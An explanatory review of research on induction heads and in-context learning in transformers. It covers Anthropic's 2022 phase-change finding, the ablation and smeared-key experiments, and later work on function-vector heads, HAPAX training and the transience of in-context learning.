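# Anthropic's induction-head phase change: what it shows about sudden capability gains in language models

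## In-context learning, induction heads and Anthropic's 2022 finding

Language models are programs trained to predict how a text continues. A trained model can also use earlier text in its input to predict or answer better, for example by reusing a surname from the first paragraph or learning a task from a few worked examples. Researchers call any such use in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

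In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that most of a model's in-context learning ability, by their measure, appears in one short stretch near the start of training rather than growing steadily. Small components known as induction heads form in the same stretch. They called this stretch a phase change and compared it to ice melting. The result is still a stock example in the field. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) return to induction heads in three separate case studies in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

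### Tokens, loss and two ways to measure in-context learning

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Training adjusts the model's weights over billions of tokens to reduce the average loss.

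The better-known measure of in-context learning is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model gets a new case right when its input includes some worked examples of the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model GPT-3, used as many examples as would fit in the input, typically 10 to 100. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with the full set. The examples therefore account for only about seven points of the final score.

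Olsson and colleagues used a different measure, which they calculated by subtracting a model's loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th and averaging the result over many passages. Tokens late in a text are easier to predict because the model has more context, so a larger token-loss difference means the model benefits more from that context. (The paper mostly reports this quantity with its sign reversed, as an "in-context learning score".) Olsson and colleagues admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token the language and type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is close to the end of their 512-token test passages. Other choices of position led to the same conclusions.

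The two measures may not rise together. Ordinary text contains few sets of worked examples, so a model could substantially raise its token-loss difference just by getting better at repeating names and phrases, without improving at an unfamiliar task. Olsson and colleagues expected the measures to correlate on average. They also conceded that their token-loss measure cannot isolate any specific behaviour, a limitation they accepted to avoid having to pick particular tasks.

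### How an induction head works

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the earlier Anthropic paper that first described induction heads, represents each token position in a transformer by a running vector of numbers. Each layer reads from these vectors and adds its results back into them. A layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, and usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

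An attention head uses query and key vectors to determine where to take information from. It computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the head converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to one. A separate set of weights determines what information the head takes from the positions it attends to.

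Olsson and colleagues used the first page of *Harry Potter* as an illustration. "The Dursleys" is split into four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". If the phrase has appeared once and the text reaches "urs" again, the model should predict "leys". Two heads in different layers can produce that prediction.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position it records the preceding token, so the vector at the first "leys" includes the information "preceded by *urs*". The induction head is in the later layer. Its query, computed from the current token "urs", matches keys that include "preceded by *urs*", so it attends to the first "leys". It then copies that token towards the output, which raises the probability of "leys". In general, after a sequence A B … A, the circuit makes B more likely, whatever A and B are.

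This mechanism takes two layers because a head scores an earlier position using only what the vector there contains, and in the first layer that is the token itself. The vector at "leys" does not yet include anything about "urs", so no query can pick it out as the token that followed "urs". A head in an earlier layer must first add that information, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot do it for one another.

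One-layer models can still copy in a limited way. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) gives the example of a sentence that begins with "Doctor Smith" and later breaks off after a second "Doctor". A one-layer model can fill in "Smith" because training has tied "Doctor" to common surnames and "Smith" to itself. It fails if "Smith" is replaced with the invented name "Gigamuru", because it has no stored associations for that name, whereas the two-layer circuit can copy a name without them.

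In their 2022 study, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour so that they could test for them in models too large to analyse weight by weight. They fed each model a string of random tokens, repeated several times. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and if its output raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens were random so that associations memorised in training could not help. The definition does not depend on the exact wiring, which is useful because the same researchers saw signs in GPT-2, an older model, of a second mechanism that uses position information to produce the same behaviour.

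### What happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers and came both with MLPs and without ("attention-only"). A further set of small models was trained only on books, to check that the results did not depend on the dataset. Six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest had 40 layers. The researchers saved snapshots of each model during training and ran the same tests on every snapshot.

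The token-loss difference rose abruptly in models with more than one layer. It stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, rose to roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion, and remained there for the rest of training. For the large models, the rise took up perhaps 1 or 2% of training. Since loss is a logarithm, a difference in nats corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. At 0.15 nats, a model gives the correct token about 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. At 0.4 nats the ratio is about 1.5, equivalent to raising a typical correct token's probability from 10% to 15%. These ratios are averages over all kinds of token, and the gain is surely much larger for some than for others.

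Induction heads formed in the same window. Heads that had shown almost no prefix matching began to score highly on it, while in the one-layer models no induction heads formed and the token-loss difference never rose much. The training loss curve also developed a visible bump. Loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, but here it fell faster for a while before slowing again. Olsson and colleagues point out that many abilities people care about, such as arithmetic, would have too small an effect on that curve to see, so a visible change must affect a great many tokens.

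During the phase change, the models got much better at predicting the "leys" in "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and they now predicted it again. An induction head would produce exactly this error, so it is in some ways better evidence of what changed than the improvements are. But the examples come from one passage, and the paper offers them as an anecdote.

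Olsson and colleagues checked whether the training schedule could have caused the jump and found no planned change in the settings that coincided with it. The small models are a partial exception. The paper's technical notes put their jump at 1 to 3 billion tokens, and their learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) was still increasing until 1.5 billion. But that increase alone cannot explain the jump, because the one-layer models followed the same schedule and had no jump.

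The timing of the window also depends on training settings. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models under many different settings and included published models of up to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads began to form after about 570,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 training tokens, where B is the number of text sequences in each weight update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. These predictions correlated with the observed starting points at 0.986, and adding model size did not improve them. So there is no reason to expect other laboratories' models to jump between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. However, Anthropic's small models trained on about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192, and for those settings the formula predicts a start just under 0.4 billion tokens, well before Anthropic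 saw one. Those sequences are longer than the ones Aoyama and colleagues used in training, and Anthropic's slow learning-rate ramp may have caused some of the delay.

### Two interventions

Two things that change at the same time may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues intervened, first on the architecture and then on the trained models.

If one-layer models miss the jump only because they cannot form induction heads, then making induction heads possible in one layer should produce it. The researchers altered the keys so that each one blends in the key of the position before:

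new keyⱼ = s · keyⱼ + (1 − s) · keyⱼ₋₁

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. With these "smeared" keys, the position of "leys" already contains some information about "urs", so the circuit no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the phase change, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models trained in the same way. The paper claims that the change also comes earlier in deeper models, but it presents results only for one and two layers.

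This is good evidence that the one-layer models were limited by their lack of access to the preceding token. It is weaker evidence about induction heads, because smearing gives that information to every head, and heads may use it for other purposes. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but left open whether larger models also rely on other mechanisms.

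The other intervention was ablation, which means removing a component to see what depends on it. The researchers ablated each attention head separately in every snapshot of the small models, more than 50,000 ablations in total, and measured the loss on 10,000 passages each time. They first ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all attention patterns fixed as recorded. This isolates what a head contributes to the content of the prediction, but it would largely miss the contribution of a previous-token head, whose main effect is on where another head attends.

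In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for nearly all of the token-loss difference from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Silencing most of the other heads increased the difference. A sensible explanation is that some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge of the language and from the context, so when silencing a head damages the general knowledge, the context has more left to contribute.

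The effect of removing an attention head is harder to interpret in a model with MLPs. In an attention-only model, the heads' contributions to the output very nearly add up, so removing one shows how much it contributed. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads, so removing one may disrupt the MLP for reasons unrelated to in-context learning. In any model, if two heads do the same work, removing only one at a time can make each look unnecessary.

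### How far the evidence reaches

Unusually, Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence. They separated the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning from the claim that these heads account for most of it.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
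| Account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The right-hand column is the one relevant to the models people use, but no ablations support it. The researchers did not run a full set on the full-scale models. The compute needed rises quickly with model size, since there are more heads to remove and each test run is larger. The timing evidence is also weak, because they had 200 snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, saved at doubling intervals. By the paper's step counts, one snapshot fell at 2.15 billion tokens and the next, for most of these models, at about 4.3 billion, so only one is inside the window. At that resolution, changes that happened some way apart would look simultaneous.

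In the 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers found heads that pass the random-string test and also do something more abstract. When a sentence appears in English, French and German, one head attends to the word in the earlier version that comes next in the translation. Another handles a made-up classification task with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. That head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. This is the nearest the study comes to few-shot learning, but it doesn't show whether the model would get fewer answers right without the head. Olsson and colleagues claim only that such evidence makes their explanation of in-context learning plausible.

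Anthropic's researchers found one rival explanation the most compelling, that models may acquire composition in general during the phase change. Composition means that a head in one layer builds on the output of a head in an earlier layer, and induction heads are one example. Large models have many more heads than small ones, so other kinds of head that work across layers may form in the same window and together account for more of the gain than induction heads do. Small models have little room for these other heads, so ablation would still show induction heads accounting for nearly all of the gain. The 2022 data don't rule out this explanation for large models.

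The paper includes comments from two outside researchers who replicated parts of the work. Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found the same pair of heads in its own two-layer attention-only models. When his group replaced the previous-token head's attention with a rule that always attends exactly one token back, they recovered 99% of the loss difference between keeping the head and removing it. A simple rule for the induction head, which finds the last occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it, recovered about 65%. Allowing the rule to match on two preceding tokens added another 10%, which still left perhaps a quarter of the head's effect unexplained, even in a two-layer model. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to two publicly available model families, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo,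 and found candidate induction heads in both, mostly from the middle layers on. The replications establish that induction heads occur in models built outside Anthropic, but they do not address how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

The abstract of Anthropic's 2022 paper describes its evidence as "preliminary and indirect", and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the paper was "not purporting to explain the entire mechanism". More than four years on, Barez and colleagues still present the causal result as one about the attention-only model and describe the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

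Researchers have since argued mostly about what the finding implies. One question is whether few-shot learning depends on the jump, since Olsson and colleagues measured loss, not task accuracy. It may depend instead on function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. Another question is whether in-context learning lasts once a model has it. The token-loss difference stayed level to the end of Anthropic's runs, but loss at the 50th token was still falling, so the underlying mechanisms could have changed without changing that difference. A third question is whether the jump is relevant to changes that appear as models grow. Olsson and colleagues suggested that studying it might help with safety problems that appear abruptly at larger sizes. However, their token-loss difference was nearly the same in small and large models, and it is not obvious that a jump within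 one training run has any bearing on jumps between models of different sizes.

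## Why the jump is sudden, and whether few-shot learning depends on it

The induction circuit has several parts, and none of them reduces the loss much until the others work. This is probably why the phase change is abrupt. Most of the evidence on whether few-shot learning depends on the phase change comes from experiments published since 2025.

### Three parts that need one another

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small transformers with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, and the model had to give its label. The researchers reassigned the labels at random in every input, so the model could not rely on memorised labels and had to use the context. The loss first settled on a plateau where the model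 split its prediction evenly between the two labels in the input and was right half the time. Then induction heads formed, the loss dropped quickly and accuracy reached 99.99%.

To find out why, the researchers used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed one part of the circuit in its ideal working form from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. Repairing a part in saved snapshots of an ordinary run is easier, but the results were misleading. Both parts they examined that way still seemed to develop suddenly, because the parts slow one another's development in an ordinary run.

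Clamping pointed to three subcircuits. One copies the previous token, another does the matching that determines where the induction head attends, and the third copies the token found there to the output by raising its probability.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | All three | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token copying | Matching, output copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
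| Output copying | Previous-token copying, matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| Previous-token copying, output copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| Previous-token copying, matching | Output copying | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues explain the pattern with a small mathematical model. Reduced to single numbers, it gives each subcircuit a strength, *a*, *b* or *c*, where 0 means absent and 1 means finished. The output depends on the product of the three:

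loss = ½(1 − abc)²

Training increases *a* at a rate set by the gradient, which has size bc(1 − abc). This is about 0.01 when all three strengths are 0.1 and about 0.22 when all three are 0.5, so growth in any one part speeds up the other two. If all three start at 0.1 and each grows continuously at a rate equal to its gradient, they take about 5 units of time to reach 0.2, during which the loss only falls from 0.499 to 0.492. Getting from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 1.4 units, and the loss falls from 0.38 to 0.04. If *b* and *c* are fixed at 1, the gradient on *a* is 1 − a, so learning is fastest at the start and slows down smoothly, with no plateau.

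The point where all three strengths are zero is a saddle point, where every gradient is zero even though the loss would fall if the three grew together. Singh and colleagues prove that increasing each strength from zero by a small amount ε lowers the loss only in proportion to ε³. With two parts, the reduction would be proportional to ε², so a circuit with more parts should spend longer on the plateau.

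*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a simplified two-layer transformer on a similar task changes only 19 independent quantities. In the paper's experiments, just three of these grew large, and they correspond to the same three subcircuits. The loss dropped in almost the same way when only those three could change. Under further simplifying assumptions, the three always emerge in the same order: output copying, then matching, then previous-token copying. Output copying can start alone because untrained attention averages everything in the context, including the right answer. In the product model, no part can start from zero alone, but in both models each part makes the next one useful to learn.

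Neither group trained its models on language, and Singh and colleagues say only that the interaction "may explain" the phase change. Anthropic's smeared-key experiment did use real text, and it gives this explanation some support because the jump came earlier but still happened, much as it did with clamping.

### Which heads few-shot learning uses

Copying an earlier token can't solve every few-shot task. If an input reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer "Cairo" is nowhere in it. The model has to work out that the task is naming capitals, which is the kind of information function-vector heads carry. To identify these heads, researchers record a head's average output over many inputs that demonstrate a task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples so they no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the recorded average. If the correct answer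 becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head in each model an induction score and a function-vector score, then took the top 2% on each. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the rest they overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models a typical function-vector head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head was about as high on the function-vector score.

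Because of this correlation, ordinary ablation of the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran ablations "with exclusion". When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and when removing function-vector heads, they skipped the top induction heads. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with 10 worked examples in each input.

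Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but exclusion eliminated most of that effect. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads still did a lot of damage, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally, which may be one reason earlier work on small models attributed so much of few-shot learning to induction heads.

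Redundancy among induction heads could hide their importance. In Singh and colleagues' small model, removing even the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1% because the others compensated. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of all heads at once, so redundancy is less of a concern for their result. However, exclusion leaves in place the heads that score highly on both measures, and some of those may contribute through induction.

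Other ablations suggest a larger role for induction heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer of models with up to 1 billion parameters, and few-shot performance fell further than after random removals. Because they chose the heads by induction score, the removed heads may also have carried task information. In their main experiment, however, increasing induction-head activity did not consistently improve few-shot performance. They reliably increased it by adding short passages to the training data, each with a run of 20 random tokens that appears twice, while keeping total compute the same. At 1 billion parameters, the best variant with these passages averaged 24.3% on standard benchmarks, compared with 24.2% for ordinary training, and ordinary training did best on a set of simpler tasks.

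The balance also depends on how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studies models that gain depth by duplicating blocks of layers during training, or that run the same block several times. In the main comparison, at 3 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these models than in a standard model, though function-vector heads remained important.

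### Heads that start as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads across eight training snapshots of each of seven models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

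Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that models learn the simple induction mechanism first, and that some heads then develop the more useful function-vector mechanism from it. They also consider another explanation, in which these heads combine induction with something else and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They think this is less likely, since removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still hurts performance a lot. But they concede that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which their conjecture does not explain.

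Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, which was one sign that the phase change might matter for few-shot learning after all. Ablating heads in the finished model can't show whether this timing was a coincidence. As Barez and colleagues point out, such an ablation shows that a head is necessary at that checkpoint, but doesn't establish that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. To establish causation, researchers have to change the training itself.

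### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, made such a change. They called their method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. If a pair of adjacent tokens had already occurred in the same input, predicting the second token did not count towards the loss. For example, once "leys" has followed "urs", predicting "leys" after a later "urs" does not count. The model still reads these repeated tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

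More direct methods had failed. When the researchers penalised the attention pattern typical of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset induction heads to random weights during training, even more of them formed.

The researchers trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same data, one with HAPAX and one in the ordinary way. The HAPAX model had no jump. Only one of its 128 heads ever passed 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and that head's score rose gradually. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated string of random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. It also did much worse on few-shot tasks that require copying. When picking the first of three listed words, its accuracy was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

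The researchers then tested both models on 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as translating a word or naming a capital, with five examples in each input. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, and a model can answer correctly by repeating it. They therefore ran a second test in which no example shared the question's answer. They later repeated the comparison at 2.8 billion parameters.

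| Model size | Test | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion | Answer kept out of examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion | Standard | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion | Answer kept out of examples | 18.4% | 30.3% |

The second test doesn't prove that HAPAX models are much better few-shot learners. HAPAX training discourages repetition, and the test favours models that don't repeat because it keeps the answer out of the examples. On sentiment classification, the larger HAPAX model scored 28.8% on the standard test and 86.7% when the right label was missing from the examples. That looks more like avoiding labels it has already seen than understanding the task. The standard test has the opposite bias, since it favours models that repeat.

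The fairest comparison is on tasks whose answers rarely recur, where both tests give nearly the same score. On these, at 1 billion parameters, the HAPAX model did at least as well without the jump as the ordinary model did with it. It averaged 6.1% against 4.3% on eight translation tasks, and 39.8% against 30.3% on four word tasks, including plurals and past tenses. Both models also improved on most tasks when given five examples instead of one, so they were not relying only on what they had learned in training.

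The timing supports the same conclusion. In two extra pairs of runs, the ordinary model's token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600. When the answer was kept out of the examples, accuracy stayed below 3% in both models until step 3,000, then rose in both at the same time. The earlier rise that Yin and Steinhardt saw may partly reflect tasks on which copying helps.

Dropping almost a third of the tokens from the loss might disrupt training whichever tokens they are. To check this, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of tokens excluded at random. At step 5,000, it repeated random strings with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% for HAPAX. So HAPAX copied poorly because of which tokens the researchers excluded, not how many. But they stopped this control at step 5,000, a quarter of the way through the main run, so it provides little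 evidence about the final few-shot scores.

The main results also come from one run of each kind. The two extra pairs of runs, on different hardware and with different numerical precision, showed the same pattern, with eight or nine strong prefix-matching heads under ordinary training and one or two under HAPAX. Even the best of these models answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly. The results could differ for larger models or for tasks that involve more reasoning.

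A more serious limitation is that HAPAX weakened induction without removing it. Şahin and colleagues tried a stricter version that also treats very similar tokens as repeats, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It reduced copying by 89% but excluded 52.5% of the tokens. Accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% when the examples didn't contain the answer. The experiment can't show whether the model did worse because it lost over half of its training signal or because few-shot learning needs some induction.

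### Does few-shot learning need induction as a stepping stone?

Function-vector heads formed anyway under HAPAX, which should have prevented or delayed them if they had to develop from strong induction heads. Removing the function-vector heads still reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. This rules out the strongest form of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, in which a large group of induction heads must form suddenly before a model can develop function-vector heads.

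A weaker form is still possible, because a little prefix matching might be enough to get function-vector heads started, and the HAPAX model had some. Some prefix matching may appear almost automatically once a model has previous-token heads. Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of an early layer that contained previous-token heads into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among those with the highest scores at the end of training. Previous-token heads also help with other tasks, such as joining pieces of words, so a model would learn them even if training didn't reward copying.

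Taking the two studies together, I think that many function-vector heads start as induction heads because copying helps early in ordinary training, and that heads can become function-vector heads by other routes when copying doesn't help early on.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, present evidence for a closer link. They estimated which training passages contributed most to induction heads in models of 14 million to 160 million parameters. Many were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Removing the passages that contributed most, up to 10% of the training set, made the heads form later, and repeating those passages made them form sooner. Removing or repeating random passages had little effect. In-context learning changed in the same direction as the heads, which Chen and colleagues call "direct causal evidence" of a functional link. But repetitive text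 could teach a model several ways of using context at once, so changing the data does not isolate induction heads as the cause. The models were also small, and Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more for few-shot learning in the smallest models they tested.

### What the token-loss difference measures

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations using the token-loss difference, they found nearly the reverse of their few-shot result. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In their smallest models, neither removal had a clear effect beyond that of removing random heads.

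HAPAX separates the two measures even more sharply. In the extra runs, the ordinary model's token-loss difference jumped to 0.45 nats and then levelled off at 0.42, close to Anthropic's figure. The HAPAX model's difference stayed near zero and later became negative, even as its few-shot accuracy rose. It became negative because repeated pairs are more common late in a text, where there is more earlier text to repeat, and HAPAX had not trained the model to predict them. The negative values therefore don't mean that context made the model worse at everything.

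The same fact explains why the ordinary measure is so sensitive to copying. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated it using only passages where copying could not predict either the 50th or the 500th token, the ordinary model still gained from context, but gradually and without a jump.

Anthropic's claim therefore holds up best as a claim about copying. Olsson and colleagues were right that most of the token-loss difference appears suddenly, along with induction heads. The gain is also useful, since nearly a third of the tokens in Şahin and colleagues' training data completed a pair that had already appeared. But the jump is a poor indicator of when a model starts learning new tasks from examples. By the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model, which never had a jump, formed past tenses from five examples with 78% accuracy, compared with 55% for the model that had one.

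## In-context learning that appears and then fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers that acquired in-context learning and then lost it, an effect they call transience. Until then, most researchers had assumed that a model would keep this ability once it emerged. The ability fades while the training loss is still falling, so the loss curve doesn't show the change.

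### A task that context or memory can solve

The researchers used 20 drawings of each of 1,600 handwritten characters and gave every character its own label. An input contains eight image-label pairs followed by a query image, and the model has to give the query's label. Three of the pairs show the query's character and three show one other character, so the model can't succeed by repeating the most common label.

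Each character keeps the same label throughout training, whereas in the clamping experiments the labels changed with every input. The model can therefore find the matching character among the examples and copy its label, which is in-context learning. It can also memorise every character's label and ignore the examples, which is in-weights learning. Both strategies give the right answer on every training input, so training accuracy can't show which one the model is using.

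Two tests separate in-context learning from memorisation. The context test shows the model four drawings each of two characters, and randomly labels one character 0 and the other 1 in place of their usual labels. Memorised labels don't help, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. The memory test uses the usual labels, but none of the examples shows the character the model must label, so the answer has to come from the weights.

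In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps, while in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues used the same settings but trained for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the context test peaked, then slowly declined until the ability was gone, while accuracy on the memory test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Researchers had previously seen some fading when part of the training data contained no matching example, which forces a model to memorise. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the model could have solved every training input by copying from the examples.

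### What slows the fading

Making the model deeper had no consistent effect. An 18-layer model peaked lower than a 12-layer one, and the ability declined about equally steeply at different depths. Wider models, which have more numbers in each position's vector, peaked higher and lost the ability more slowly. To find out why, the researchers trained models on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. The wider models therefore probably did better because they had more room for both strategies, not because they were better at in-context learning itself.

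Training on more characters also slowed the fading, and it helped more than adding drawings of each character. The researchers compared two training sets of 256,000 images each. A model trained on 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each kept in-context learning longer than one trained on 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each, perhaps because each character appeared less often.

Moderately skewed data had a similar effect. In natural text, a few words are very common and most are rare, roughly following Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α. When α was 1, in-context learning peaked much later and then declined gently, but when α was 2, a handful of characters dominated the data and in-context learning never appeared.

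L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, was the only change that seemed to stop the fading altogether. With a suitable penalty, in-context learning no longer declined within the length of the runs, and in-weights learning rose and faded instead. Too large a penalty brought the fading back. Penalising only the MLPs helped, while penalising only the attention layers did not. Other research has found that MLPs store much of what a model memorises, so this result fits the idea that in-context learning fades because memorisation displaces it.

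Singh and colleagues suggest that language's large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies may be why nobody had reported fading in large language models. As a step towards language, they replaced the images with token vectors from the LLaMA models. In-context learning faded on all eight datasets they built this way, and sooner than with images. But only the vectors came from a language model, and the task was still to match items to arbitrary labels.

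### A hybrid of memory and context

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading in a model small enough to analyze in detail. It had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each input had two image-label pairs and a query image. The images came from 12,800 characters, with 20 images of each. The researchers used four tests. In the table, the query is character X. During training, X always has label 24 and Y always has label 25.

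| Test | Examples in the input | Answer | What the test measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | X: 0, Y: 1 | 0 | Learning a new pairing from the examples |
| Memory | A: 7, B: 9 | 24 | Recalling the label unaided |
| Hybrid | A: 24, B: 9 | 24 | Recalling the label when it is in the input |
| Flip | X: 25, Y: 24 | 25 from context, 24 from memory | Which strategy dominates |

After in-context learning had faded, the model chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time on the hybrid test. On the memory test it scored only 0.08%, even in a run 16 times as long. The model had memorised which label belonged to each character, but it could use that knowledge only if the label was in the input for it to copy. The paper calls this "context-constrained in-weights learning". Since the hybrid still needs the input, it counts as in-context learning in the broad sense, but the ability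 to learn a new pairing from the examples had faded.

The change takes place in the first layer. While in-context learning lasts, the two layers form an ordinary induction circuit, in which previous-token heads in the first layer add information about each image to the position of the label after it. Later, these heads attend to the label instead of the image before it. The researchers believe that the heads now turn each label into something like a typical image of its character, although they could not confirm this directly. The second-layer heads still compare the query with the label positions and copy the best match, but the match now depends on which character the label went with in training rather than on the image beside it.

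To check this, the researchers combined layers from different points in the same run. They put the second layer from the end of training into earlier snapshots, and from the end of the initial plateau onwards the model behaved almost exactly as it had originally, including while it was learning from context. When they held the first layer fixed at one snapshot, the model's behaviour stayed as it was at that point. This is relevant to the falling induction scores that Yin and Steinhardt saw in language models, because a head can stop behaving like an induction head when an earlier layer changes, even if the head itself does not.

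### Why the hybrid helps in-context learning and then displaces it

Each part of an induction circuit is of little use until the others work, as the product model of sudden learning showed. When Singh and colleagues trained the two-layer model on data that only in-context learning could solve, it got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from the end of an ordinary run. So in-context learning appears more easily when the data also allow the hybrid, because the hybrid provides the second-layer parts as it slowly forms.

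However, that second layer came from a model that had once learned from context, and it might have kept something from that phase. The researchers therefore took second layers from a model trained only on data that the hybrid could solve. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training inputs still allowed in-context learning to develop. Those taken sooner had not developed enough, and those taken later had probably become too specialised. If the hybrid was already complete when the model switched to ordinary training data, in-context learning never appeared.

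The two strategies need the first layer to do different things, which is why one eventually displaces the other. Singh and colleagues extended the product model to capture this:

loss = (context error + μ) × hybrid error + α|a|²|d|²

*a* is the first-layer part that in-context learning needs, and *d* is the one the hybrid needs. Both errors also depend on the shared second-layer parts. The last term, where α is a positive constant, penalises having *a* and *d* at once. In the simulation, *d* has 160 components and *a* has 20, so *d* takes longer to learn and in-context learning forms first.

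μ gives the hybrid its long-run advantage. When μ is 0.1, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of at least 0.1 times the hybrid error, so training keeps improving the hybrid. Once the hybrid error reaches zero, in-context learning no longer reduces the loss, and the last term pushes *a* towards zero. When μ is zero, in-context learning can remove the whole loss by itself and does not fade.

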